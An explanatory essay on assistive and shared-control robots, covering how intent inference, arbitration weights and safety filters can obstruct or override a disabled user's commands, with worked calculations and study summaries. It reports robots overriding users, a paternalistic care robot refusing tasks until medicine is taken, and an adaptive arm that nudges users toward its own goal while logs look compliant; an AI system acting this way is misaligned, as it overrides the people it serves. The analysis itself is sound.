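# Robots that obstruct or override people's decisions

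## How a robot can come between a decision and its execution

Robots that help people in their daily lives can also keep them from doing what they have decided to do. For example, a woman with little strength in her hands might use a joystick to steer a motorised arm on her wheelchair. If she decides to take a mug from the table and pushes the joystick towards it, the arm may go to a glass instead. Nobody has forbidden her the mug or talked her out of taking it, but the arm has not carried out her decision.

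Such an arm is an assistive robot. *Emerging Technologies With Potential Care and Support Applications for Older People* describes assistive robotics as the field that develops robots to help people manage physical and social difficulties. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, the philosopher Paul Formosa (2021) defines social robots as robots that appear to express and perceive human emotions and that communicate through dialogue and cues such as gaze and gesture. Service robots do useful work for people outside manufacturing, such as cleaning floors, delivering parcels or carrying plates to restaurant tables. These classes overlap, and a robot that greets a nursing-home resident and hands her a glass of water belongs to all three.

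### From the decision to the motion

Several steps lie between the woman's decision and the mug. She signals her decision with the joystick. The robot's software estimates from partial evidence what she is trying to do, which engineers call intent inference. The software then chooses a motion. If it has its own plan, a rule called arbitration determines how much weight her command and that plan each receive. The motors carry out the chosen motion. If the arm goes wrong, her only remaining resort is user override, the power to cancel or reverse what the robot has chosen.

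Any of these links can fail while the others work. The robot may persuade her to want something else before she touches the joystick. Her signal may be too coarse to distinguish the mug from the glass, since the two can lie in almost the same direction from the gripper and a tremor makes the direction harder to read. The software may rank the glass as the likelier target because it is nearer, or because she took the glass yesterday. Even if the software identifies the mug correctly, arbitration may favour the robot's own plan, or a safety filter (software that changes or blocks commands unless it judges them safe) may reject a mug of hot tea. During the motion, the arm may reach the limit of its joints, or another robot may be in the way. The stop button may be placed where she cannot press it before the gripper closes.

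Many of these failures look the same to the person in the wheelchair, but they need very different remedies. A better camera helps if the software misidentified the target, but not if it identified the target correctly and gave her command too little weight.

An arm that stops just short of the mug obstructs her by preventing the action she intends without substituting another, while an arm that fetches the glass overrides her by doing something other than what she commanded. After an obstruction she can try again or call someone, but after an override she may first have to get rid of the glass.

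A robot can block a decision because it malfunctions or because it was designed to. When a motor wears out or the wireless connection drops, the arm fails by its makers' own standard and needs repair. Formosa mentions a robot that stops working properly after a firmware update, which leaves a person who has come to depend on it less able to achieve her goals. A safety filter that blocks hot drinks is working as designed when it blocks the mug, so anyone who objects is objecting to a choice that somebody made. Wrong guesses fall in between. Each one surprises the user, but a designer who releases a system that guesses wrong one time in twenty has accepted that rate, so it makes sense to count the errors as part of the design.

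### Deciding and carrying out

The idea that a person can keep the power to decide but lose the power to act comes from the ethics of long-term care. Bart Collopy argued in 1988 that conflicts over autonomy in such care can arise when people overlook basic distinctions within the concept. He used case studies to show how six polarities within autonomy each give rise to ethical problems. One is between decisional autonomy, the ability and freedom to make one's own decisions, and executional autonomy, the ability and freedom to carry them out.

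Traditional bioethics paid little attention to whether people could carry out their decisions. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, explains that it defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions for oneself without coercion or undue influence. That definition fits a hospital patient who must choose between treatments, but it fits a nursing home badly, because a resident may know exactly when she wants to get up and still have to lie in bed until somebody comes to lift her.

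Maitland also describes how people who lose the ability to act unaided can lose their say in decisions as well. Her example is Mrs. White, a widow of 83 who has broken a hip and lives alone with two cats in a cluttered apartment. A nurse proposes more hours of help and raises the possibility of assisted living, and Mrs. White turns down both. Nothing in the case suggests that she cannot think, but others often override the choices of people in her position on grounds of safety. Maitland quotes Collopy's warning that others may construe "physical frailty as cognitive frailty".

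In practice, executional autonomy depends heavily on other people. In *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues (2023) observed 17 residents of two Dutch care units during morning care, meals and activities, for about three hours each on average. The residents could maintain autonomy only when staff, family or friends responded to their signals. Two residents had aphasia, a loss of language. One made her wishes very clear without words and could carry out decisions herself. The other had handed her decisions to her husband, who spent most of the day with her. Helpers like him serve as the interpretation link, and they can draw on years of knowing the person.

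Institutions can also obstruct people's decisions. In *Developing a person-centred care environment aiming to enhance the autonomy*, a second study from 2023, van Loon, Janssen and colleagues note that schedules, checklists and protocols help to organise care but hinder autonomy once they take precedence over the people concerned. A robot has a protocol written into its software. A nurse can adjust the breakfast schedule when a resident objects, but a robot can do so only if a programmer has provided for the objection.

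An assistive robot helps a person carry out a decision when it supplies the movement the person can't make and doesn't change the decision. The participants in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* wanted roughly this from Stretch, a wheeled robot with an extending arm. They wanted to tell it to bring a bottle of water without having to steer it, and they wanted the final say, including the ability to overrule what it did.

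A robot that helps a person carry out her decisions can also prevent her from doing so. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* discusses Sharkey and Sharkey's concern about robots with paternalistic programming, which interferes with a person's choices for her own good. Such a robot might refuse other tasks until a patient has taken her medicine. The refusal doesn't impair her judgement, but if the robot is her only means of getting a book from the shelf, she can't get the book, whereas an able-bodied person could fetch it herself.

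### Control as a part of agency

*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) takes its definition of agency from Carina Prunkl's 2022 work. People have agency when they are "able to act on the beliefs and values they hold", which implies that they have meaningful options and that their choices make a practical difference to their lives. If the wheelchair arm's software recognises only glasses, the arm will deliver a glass every time its user decides on one, but she will still lack meaningful options. Formosa makes the same point with Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit who can choose only between eating, sleeping and scratching his left ear.

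Abbo and colleagues compiled their list of values in two stages. They searched four databases for papers from 2006 to 2023 on social robots and ethics in healthcare, education and the home, and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 papers. Two reviewers copied out 235 passages and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values. In two online focus groups, six experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology then analysed fictional scenarios and criticised the list. The revised list has 26 topics under eight values, and the team published it as the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for designers.

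One of the 26 topics is control, described as "The robot does not physically constrain or force the user." It was originally listed under a value called empowerment, and its early description also required that the human remain in the loop. The experts advised dropping empowerment as a separate value and moving control to agency. The final description omits the requirement about the loop and adds the word "physically." Read strictly, it does not cover the wheelchair arm, because an arm that fetches the wrong vessel does not physically constrain or force the user. The commentary on the HRI Value Compass' *Agency* page is broader. It includes robots that override or pressure people, and a domestic assistant that limits what its user can choose to do. The broader reading is more useful for assistive robots, because a person who acts through a machine can lose control without anything touching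 them.

This topic draws on eight papers, six of which include empirical studies. According to the HRI Value Compass, participants in research on rules for care robots rejected physical restraint outright, even when it was meant to help, but accepted repeated reminders to take medicine. Some older adults insisted on the right to decline a robot's suggestions about exercise. However, these findings all concern social robots. Abbo and colleagues excluded service robots and physical assistive technologies from their review, and the literature they found is mostly North American and Western European.

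The HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy* page puts persuasion in a different category, autonomy, which there means freedom of thought, because a robot that persuades or nudges affects the decision itself. Suppose the wheelchair arm could speak and remarked that its user had drunk a lot of coffee today. If she changed her mind and asked for the glass, the arm would bring it as before, but this time it would be following her command. Any complaint would be about how she came to give that command. The robot that withholds its help until the patient takes her medicine fits both categories, because it obstructs one action in order to change her decision about another.

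The terms here are easy to confuse. Maitland uses "agency" for the freedom to choose among options and "action" for the freedom to carry out the choice. The HRI Value Compass uses "agency" for the physical side and "autonomy" for the mental one, so "agency" can mean either half of Collopy's pair, deciding or carrying out the decision. Psychologists also use "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Collopy's terms are clumsier than any of these, but they make it clear which half is meant.

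### Whether a robot's autonomy comes at the user's expense

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot chooses and carries out actions without human input. A common view is that robot autonomy and user autonomy are zero-sum, so every decision that passes to the robot is one its user no longer makes. Formosa finds this view in the work of Floridi and Cowls and tests it on examples.

Corti is a machine-learning system that analyses emergency calls and alerts the operator if the caller is at risk of a heart attack. As long as Corti only issues alerts, the operator decides whether to send an ambulance. If Corti sent ambulances by itself and no one could intervene, the autonomy it gained would be exactly the decision-making power the operator lost.

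In Formosa's other example, by contrast, a robot's autonomy helps a person do what she wants. Sally cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. With a robot that makes tea on request, she can adopt an aim that she couldn't before. The robot chooses its own route and avoids the cat's tail. A robot with no autonomy would give Sally more control, but she would have to put down the novel to steer it by remote control.

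Formosa states a limit to this argument. Sally gains because she hands over choices she does not care about. If a robot decides which phone calls to put through or which school a child should attend, it takes over choices that matter, and the person loses some autonomy even if she agreed to the arrangement and the robot chooses well.

The distinction between a decision and its execution therefore depends on which choices matter, and to whom. An engineer may see "get a drink" as the decision and the choice of cup as a detail of execution, like the route around the cat. The woman in the wheelchair may want the mug because its handle is the one thing she can grip, or because she has drunk from it for thirty years. George Agich, whose work Maitland discusses, held that most of the decisions people make are ordinary and habitual, and that choices in elder care should reflect who the person is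 and what she values. If he is right, Formosa's distinction still holds, but a designer cannot apply it without knowing what matters to the person, because a choice that seems small may be important to her.

How the handover works also matters. Formosa distinguishes robots that act only when the user opts in, robots that act unless the user opts out, and robots that offer no way to opt out. An opt-in robot might offer advice on clothes when asked, while an opt-out robot might detect a fall and call the emergency services unless the person cancels within ten seconds. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* notes that waiting for explicit agreement supports the user's awareness and control but requires more communication from her, while acting unless she objects requires less but may seem to take over her autonomy. For the people Collopy had in mind, an opt-out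 has the further weakness that it protects only those who can object in time. Someone whose speech is slow may effectively have no way to opt out if she has only ten seconds to cancel.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, also challenge the zero-sum view by examining how researchers measure robot autonomy. Of the 500 papers they reviewed, 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those equated a robot's autonomy with the absence of a human operator. *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care* grades care robots on a scale of this type, from low autonomy, where a user directly controls or closely supervises the robot, to high autonomy, where the robot needs no user control. On some such scales, 90 per cent human involvement means 10 per cent robot involvement by definition, so researchers who use them assume the zero-sum result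 before studying any users.

Kim and colleagues replace the single scale with two independent ones, one for how far the human operator is absent while the robot runs and one for how far the robot pursues a goal. In this approach, which they call general-sum, the contributions of human and robot need not add up to a fixed total. In a closely supervised drone swarm, both the operator and the robots are highly involved, while a robot that wanders at random has neither an operator nor a goal. Shared control, in which the person's input and the robot's plan together determine the motion, involves both human and robot.

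A human and a robot can both be heavily involved in a task, but this does not mean the user benefits. The wheelchair user and the robotic arm share control and both do a lot, yet the user still gets the wrong drink. Involvement measures how much each party contributes, not whose decision prevails. Kim and colleagues conclude only that robot autonomy can erode or enhance human autonomy.

Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, found only 22 empirical studies and no clear trend in any group of factors they examined. Industrial robots were associated with lower autonomy for workers on repetitive, monotonous tasks and higher autonomy for those doing social or computer-based work. The most direct evidence on the zero-sum claim comes from a survey of people who had worked alongside collaborative robots. Respondents reported the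 most autonomy when the robot helped as needed, rather than continuously or not at all. If each increase in a robot's contribution reduced the person's autonomy, they would have reported the most with no help. However, the survey measured autonomy with a single question, and the results differed between groups. As-needed help suited women and older respondents, while younger ones felt most autonomous when the robot did not help at all.

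## When the robot's guess outweighs the person's command

A robot that helps only as needed still has to work out what the person is trying to do, and people seldom tell it in words. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that people cannot always specify a goal exactly, such as the spot where they want to put something down. They also cite earlier findings that explicit instructions make collaboration less effective. Most shared-control systems therefore infer the goal from the joystick, treating each push as both a command to move and evidence of what the person wants.

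### How the software guesses the goal

The usual method starts from a list of possible goals, which a camera and an object-recognition program can supply. Suppose the wheelchair user's list contains a mug on the left and a glass on the right. With no reason to favour either, the software gives each a probability of 0.5. It also contains a model of how people steer, from which it can calculate how likely a given push would be if she wanted the mug and how likely if she wanted the glass. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood of the push and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

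P(mug | push) = P(push | mug) × P(mug) / [P(push | mug) × P(mug) + P(push | glass) × P(glass)]

If a leftward push is 1.5 times as likely when the person wants the mug as when they want the glass, one push raises the probability of "mug" to 0.6, a second to 0.69 and a third to about 0.77. Each push multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after three they are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. Engineers call these probabilities the robot's belief. A real system updates them many times a second, so a "push" here stands for a short spell of steering in one direction.

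The figure of 1.5 depends on the steering model. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a common model in which the likelihood of a push rises exponentially with the progress it makes towards the goal, minus a penalty for effort. A constant in the exponent sets how accurately people are assumed to steer. If a designer doubles that constant, the factor of 1.5 becomes 2.25 in a symmetrical layout, and the same three pushes raise the probability of "mug" to 0.92. A setting that suits someone with a steady hand will make the software overconfident about what someone with a tremor wants, because it treats stray movements as deliberate.

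Now suppose she wants the sugar bowl, which stands beyond the mug and which the camera has missed. Her pushes fit neither listed goal well. Each might have a likelihood of 0.03 under "mug" and 0.02 under "glass", compared with 0.3 and 0.2 for a push from someone who wanted the mug. Rescaling removes this difference because it keeps only the ratio between the two likelihoods, so after three pushes the probability of "mug" is again 0.77, even though her actual goal isn't on the list.

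A designer can add an entry for "something else" and give every push a likelihood of, say, 0.1 under it. If all three entries start out equal, three pushes towards the sugar bowl raise the probability of "something else" to 0.97, and the arm can leave the steering to her. Three ordinary pushes towards the mug still raise "mug" to 0.75, so the extra entry interferes little when she wants the mug. The 0.1 is hard to choose because if it is too high, the arm will stop helping anyone who steers unsteadily.

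The problem of the missing goal remains even without an explicit model. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that learn to predict intentions from muscle signals, gaze or movement. These systems can be very accurate with enough data, but they often struggle with intentions absent from the training data, and their predictions are hard to explain.

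### Blending the guess with the command

Once the software has a likely goal, it can plan its own motion towards it. In 2013 Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa published an influential account of how to combine that motion with the person's command, which they called policy blending. As Javdani and colleagues explain, it covers many older schemes as special cases, including robots that take over completely and virtual forces that push the user away from obstacles. The usual formula is a weighted average:

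u = (1 − a)·u_person + a·u_robot

Here u is the velocity sent to the motors, and a is the arbitration weight, which runs from 0 (full control to the person) to 1 (full control to the robot). Designers commonly make this weight increase with the software's confidence.

Suppose a, the weight on the robot's command, equals the probability of the most likely goal, which is 0.77 after three pushes. The woman then decides she wants the glass and pushes the joystick fully to the right. If motion towards the mug counts as positive, the result is 0.23 × (−1) + 0.77 × 1 = 0.54. The arm keeps moving towards the mug at 54 per cent of full speed, even though she is pushing fully the other way. Once a exceeds 0.5, an opposing push the same size as the robot's command cannot stop the arm, and she cannot push any harder because the joystick is already at its limit.

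She can still get her way if she keeps pushing, as long as the software keeps counting her pushes as evidence. One push to the right lowers the probability of "mug" to 0.69 and the arm's speed to 0.38 of the maximum. A second lowers the speed to 0.2, a third stops the arm, and a fourth makes the glass the likelier goal. But if she had pushed towards the mug ten times before changing her mind, its probability would have reached 0.98, and she would need ten pushes to the right to make the two goals equally likely again. The more consistently she has steered, the longer the arm takes to follow a change of mind, and the gripper may close before it does.

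The confidence measure matters as much as the evidence. With two goals, confidence can be the higher probability minus the lower. This gives 0.54 instead of 0.77, and her opposing push would then slow the arm to less than a tenth of full speed. Another measure, which Javdani and colleagues took from Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, defines confidence as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. This number also rises when the hand passes close to the glass on its way to the mug. If a designer used it directly as a and the predicted target stayed the same, the person would permanently lose control at half the cutoff distance. The arm would then keep moving toward the target however hard she pushed away, and a would rise as it got closer.

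The robot's own movements can also make it more confident in its guess. Many programs simplify the calculation by comparing where the hand started with where it is now. But the robot has moved the hand as well, so the program counts the robot's own motion towards the mug as evidence that the person wants the mug. Javdani and colleagues warn of this feedback and calculate the probabilities from the joystick inputs alone to avoid it. This only partly solves the problem, because their model also shifts probability to a goal when the hand stays close to it, and the robot may have helped to bring the hand there.

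### When averaging causes a collision

A different objection applies even when the software interprets the person's intentions perfectly. If she is driving her wheelchair towards a pillar, she might steer left around it while the chair's software plans a route to the right. Both routes are safe, but if the two commands have equal weight, their average takes her straight into the pillar. Giving the software's command much more weight makes the chair go right and overrides her safe choice, while giving hers much more weight leaves her with no help.

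Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argued from cases like this that averaging itself is the problem and that no rule for setting the weight a would fix it. He proved that linear blending is in general optimal only when the models of the person and of the robot each have a single favoured route. When there are several good ways around an obstacle, blending sacrifices some combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person.

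His alternative keeps every safe route under consideration and multiplies the robot's rating of each by a factor that shrinks as the route departs from the person's heading. Suppose the software rates the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left-hand one at 0.4. The left-hand route matches her steering, so its factor is 1. The right-hand route lies two units away, and with a bell-shaped penalty of unit width its factor is e⁻², or about 0.14. The left-hand route then scores 0.4, about five times the right-hand route's 0.08, so the chair goes left, although the software on its own would have gone right. If she steers at the pillar, the chair takes one of the safe routes beside it.

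Trautman tested none of this in experiments. Ten years later, in *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) objected that probabilistic methods of this kind often reduce to linear blending, because many of them represent the person's intention as a single bell curve centred on her current command. Their controller learns from recorded behaviour that a person may take any of several paths, then combines those possibilities with her latest command. They tested it on navigation tasks, with people using a keyboard and monkeys steering through neural implants, and reported more accurate estimates of intention than earlier methods. They did not test a robot arm, which faces the same choice of ways around an obstacle when it reaches into a crowded cupboard.

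### Helping before the goal is clear

Blended assistance can be timid or aggressive. A timid rule keeps the robot's share of control, a, near zero until the software is almost certain, while an aggressive rule raises it on weak evidence. The most aggressive rules switch a from 0 to 1 once the software's confidence reaches a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 would hand the arm to the robot after three pushes, and a threshold of 0.9 would do so after six. Timid rules protect people from wrong guesses but may leave them to do most of the work.

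Javdani and colleagues measured that drawback in a feeding task. They asked 23 able-bodied people to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick and a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, and participants pressed a button to switch between three modes. Under a blending rule based on Dragan and Srinivasa's, the software's confidence in its prediction of the goal was too low for it to help 69 per cent of the time. It first reached the confidence threshold after 29.4 seconds on average. By then participants had done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. Blending was not significantly better than unassisted steering in success, speed or the number of mode switches.

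The alternative they tested does not wait for a single answer. Shervin Javdani, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell had introduced it in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). For every possible motion, the software works out how costly it would be to finish the task from there under each goal. It then weights these costs by the goals' probabilities and chooses the motion with the lowest total:

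expected cost of a motion = Σ P(goal) × cost of finishing if that is the goal

Every bite requires the fork to point down, so turning it down helps whichever bite the person wants, and the robot can do it immediately. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot adds no movement of its own. The "hindsight" in the name refers to the software acting as if it will learn the true goal at the next step, a shortcut it uses because the exact calculation is too slow for a moving arm.

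With this planner, participants were faster and got the bite they wanted more often than with blending or unassisted steering. A fully autonomous arm was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

The planner also overrode people when the camera slightly misjudged the position of a bite. Participants tried to nudge the fork into place, but the planner kept moving it back to the wrong spot. Some succeeded anyway. In these cases the software had identified the right bite, so a better guess about the goal would not have helped. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such struggles and reduce its assistance.

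Similar struggles appeared in an earlier experiment, in which ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and moved the joystick less with the planner than with blending, but felt less in control. The recordings showed that some people let the arm do most of the movement and pushed the joystick only to select the object. Others, who preferred blending, often pushed against the planner's motion. Sometimes they would have done so even if the software had known their goal, because they wanted the arm to take a different path from the one the planner had calculated as best.

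### When the robot holds to its own plan

All these methods assume that the person has chosen the right goal and try to help her reach it. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017). People sometimes choose a grip that will slip, or a bottle too heavy for the robot's arm. The researchers reasoned that a robot with better information might lead the person towards the better choice, if she is willing to follow.

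Their software therefore estimates her goal and her adaptability, which is the probability that she will switch to the robot's goal once she sees the arm moving towards it. The arm starts towards its own goal. If she then turns the joystick the same way, the estimate of her adaptability rises and the arm continues. If she keeps pushing towards her original goal, the estimate falls and the arm eventually follows her.

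Two people carrying a table have an incentive to compromise, because neither gets anywhere if they pull in opposite directions. A joystick exerts no force on the robot's arm, so a program rewarded only for the task would ignore it. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot a reason to yield by adding a penalty for disagreement. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step at odds with the person. Leaving aside the software's uncertainty and the lower weight it gives to later rewards, a four-step dispute loses 1.28 points, which is more than the one point gained by reaching the better bottle instead of the other.

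The experimenters tested the method with 51 people, who used a joystick and a robotic arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each participant said which bottle the robot should take first, and the experimenters then programmed the other one as the better choice. One group worked with a robot that always went to the bottle programmed as better, a second with one that followed the participant, and a third with the adaptive version. Each person did the task three times. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 participants guided the arm in the last round to the bottle programmed as better, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that followed them, 15 of 17 kept to their own choice throughout.

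The comparison shows that the robot's behaviour caused the switch, but it is less clear that anyone was better off. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and one was "better" only because the experimenters had assigned it an extra point. The participants had also heard beforehand that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Some may have concluded that the robot knew something, and others may just have found it easier to give way. They trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them, and their trust in it was not significantly different from their trust in the one that obeyed, so people may not object when a robot steers them this way.

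Like the robot that withholds its help until the patient takes her medicine, the adaptive arm changes a person's decision by obstructing an action. In a log of the joystick inputs, the arm would still appear to have done as its user asked. In simulations, even users with an adaptability of zero sometimes ended at the robot's goal. They had begun by steering straight ahead, which suited either goal, and by the time the software detected their resistance, the arm was so close to its own goal that it kept going.

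### Staying close to the person's command

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did away with the list of goals in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network by trial and error to score every available action, given the robot's situation and the person's current command. One part of the reward was fixed and penalised things that are bad whatever the goal, such as tipping over. The other part depended on the person's aim, and she could supply it just by indicating at the end whether the robot had succeeded.

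The robot does not simply carry out the action with the highest score. It first discards the poor ones and then picks, from those that remain, the action closest to the person's command. With scores measured upwards from the worst action, an action is acceptable if

score(action) ≥ (1 − t) × score(best action)

where t is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Suppose moving towards the mug scores 10, moving towards the glass 8 and hitting the table 0. With a tolerance of 0.3 the cutoff is 7, so a command to move towards the glass goes through unchanged. With a tolerance of 0.1 the cutoff is 9, and the arm moves towards the mug instead. A safety filter works on a similar principle but judges commands by their safety and not by their expected success.

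Reddy and colleagues had a practical reason to keep the robot's actions close to the person's commands. People steer by watching what their actions do. If the robot keeps ignoring them, they lose this feedback and their commands get worse, so the robot has poorer evidence of what they want. A robot arm that overrides its user too often may therefore make her seem less able to control it herself.

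Twelve people tested the method on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The software was not given the flags' location and had to infer it from the player's commands. With a tolerance of 0.6, every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often than when flying alone. Person and software together also succeeded more often than the software alone, but crashed more often. Participants found the assistance somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much in order to keep the craft stable. The complaint about slowness concerns the fixed part of the reward, which penalised speed even for players who wanted to descend quickly.

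Four other people flew a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and had to land it with its camera facing a chosen object. They tended to turn the drone to face the object and then let the software fly it to the landing pad. In this experiment the tolerance was 1 whenever they pressed a key, so every command went through, and 0 when they pressed nothing.

Letting go therefore gave the software complete control. The same was true in the Lunar Lander study, so its designers had to add a separate key for players who wanted the engines off. Javdani and colleagues' planner also keeps moving the robot towards the likely goals when the joystick is at rest, and in Liu and colleagues' system the robot takes over fully once the user releases the stick. This is convenient for someone who tires easily and trusts the arm to finish. But an unassisted arm stops when its user lets go, and a person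 who releases the joystick in alarm probably expects an assisted one to stop too.

Software that learns from experience may also work poorly for people whose signals differ from those it was trained on. Reddy and colleagues trained the software with several kinds of simulated pilot. One of them signalled only the direction of the landing site and ignored gravity. It succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts with software trained on its own signals, and in none with software trained on a pilot that steered well but reacted slowly. Someone who operates a joystick with her chin may signal her wishes as clearly as other users, but in a way the software has not learned to interpret.

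### Telling a slip from a change of mind

The methods described so far mostly accept the input device's signal as the person's command, even if they allow for some imprecision. But for many people with severe impairments, the device itself introduces errors. A sip-and-puff interface, for example, turns soft and hard breaths through a straw into commands, but fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can make a soft puff register as a hard one.

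In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) modelled the breath the person intended separately from the breath the device measured. They first asked each participant to produce particular sips and puffs and recorded how often the device registered something else. They also tested how well participants remembered which breath did what. The software inferred the intended command from each person's error rates and the needs of the task.

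For example, suppose a soft puff drives the robot forward and a hard puff changes its mode. The device misreads one in five of a person's soft puffs as hard and registers four in five of her hard puffs correctly. It now registers a hard puff when she is nine times as likely to want to drive forward as to change mode. A misread soft puff has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a real hard puff has a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the chance that she meant a soft puff is about 69 per cent. The software intervenes only if its uncertainty is below a set limit, and otherwise passes on the command as measured.

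Ten participants steered a simulated robot along set paths under three conditions: no assistance, blocking of commands that the software judged unintended, and replacement of those commands with the inferred ones. Replacement, a form of override, gave the shortest times and the most successful trials. Blocking, which only obstructs, took even longer than no assistance. This was because the robot's modes were arranged in a circle, so two switches one way had the same effect as one switch the other way. Without assistance, people could take the longer route quickly. The blocking software rejected every switch that was not on the shortest route, so participants had to stop and think about which breath it would accept. Some of the rejected commands were probably intended but inefficient.

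An override can therefore serve a person better than an obstruction if it restores the command she meant to give. However, the experiment favoured overriding because the software knew the path and the best sequence of switches in advance, information that nobody can give a robot arm at a kitchen table. Gopinath and colleagues also note that the corrections happened without the user's awareness, which spares her effort but means she may not notice a wrong correction until the robot has moved.

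When a command suddenly contradicts the software's prediction, it may be a slip or a change of mind. Song and colleagues call this the action-noise dilemma. If the software filters out the command, the person may end up at a goal she no longer wants, but if it obeys, she gets no protection from slips. Some systems hand back control when the disagreement passes a threshold, but Song and colleagues object that a large disagreement isn't necessarily deliberate, since a muscle spasm can also cause one.

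They propose to weigh the prediction against the known reliability of the input device. This makes statistical sense, but it means that the people with the least reliable input, who often need the most help, will find it hardest to change the robot's course. In the earlier example, the woman might push once towards the glass when "mug" has a probability of 0.77. If her joystick is so precise that this push is nine times as likely when she wants the glass as when she wants the mug, the probability of "mug" falls to 0.27 and the arm changes course. If her device is so noisy that the push is only 1.5 times as likely, the probability falls to 0.69 and the arm continues towards the mug.

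### Showing people what the robot has inferred

If the software sometimes guesses wrong, it helps to show the person its guess before the arm acts. Two studies from June 2026 tested this, one with displays and one with the arm's movement.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people from a university campus shelve groceries and sort recycling with a robotic arm. Participants used the arm without assistance, with silent assistance, and with four kinds of feedback. In two of these, a tablet drew either a box around the object the software currently guessed was the goal, or boxes around all the candidates with a confidence score for each. In the other two, a voice either named the new goal whenever the guess changed or read out the most likely candidates with their percentages. The same software guessed the goals and blended the commands throughout.

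With all four kinds of feedback, the software's guess matched the goal of the task more of the time and changed less often during a trial. Since the software was identical, the improvement must have come from the participants. Someone who wants the bottle but sees a box around the cup can push more distinctly towards the bottle. Showing every candidate with its score did not consistently help further, and it suited people better on the simple shelving task than on the cluttered recycling task. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the recycling task.

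The experimenters had set the goals, so the right object was always among those the software could recognise. The fuller display might help more when the right object is not among them. The woman who wants the sugar bowl would see boxes around the mug and the glass but none around the bowl, and would know that the software would not guess it however carefully she steered.

Liu and colleagues used no screen. They changed the way the robot moves so that its path reveals its guess, a property known as legibility. When a mug and a glass stand close together, the shortest path to either looks the same for most of the way. Their software compares how likely a movement would be from someone heading for the inferred goal and from someone heading for the most similar alternative:

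legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | closest rival)

A movement straight ahead might have likelihoods of 0.30 and 0.29, which gives a legibility of 0.03. A swing to the left with likelihoods of 0.20 and 0.05 gives 1.39. The robot chooses the movement that best combines legibility with progress towards the goal.

In a simulation, 20 participants steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants thought the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials and identified its inferred target in 54 per cent, hardly better than chance. Moderately legible motion raised both figures to 96 per cent. A stronger setting raised them to 99 per cent, but some participants found it too assertive. Fifteen people then used a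 real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent, apparently because they could see that the robot had understood and let it finish. The detours lengthened each reach by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

Seeing a wrong guess is useful only if the person can still correct it. In Liu and colleagues' system, the user's command starts with a weight of 0.6, enough to outweigh the robot's. Her weight can drop to 0.2 as the software grows more confident and the arm gets closer to the inferred target. If the guess is wrong at that point, the arm will still approach the wrong object at 60 per cent of full speed even if she pushes fully the other way. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, but they acknowledge that legible motion combined with high robot authority could make such a guess harder for the user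 to ignore.

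## When a safety function stops or changes the person's command

A safety filter checks whether a person's command would lead to something its designer has defined as a failure, such as a collision. It doesn't need to infer her goal, so it avoids the errors that software can make when it blends her command with a wrong guess about that goal. This makes the filter more predictable than a robot arm that infers goals, but it also responds the same way to someone who has a good reason to approach an obstacle and someone who hasn't seen it.

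The filter predicts many times a second where the current command would take the robot. It lets the command through unchanged if the result is safe, and otherwise substitutes the safe command closest to the one the person gave. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes this as modifying the command "as little as necessary" to satisfy the safety condition.

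Engineers often build such filters from a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of what the designer allows. For a powered wheelchair that must stay half a metre from obstacles, it can be

h = distance − 0.5

The filter lets h shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left:

rate at which h falls ≤ k × h

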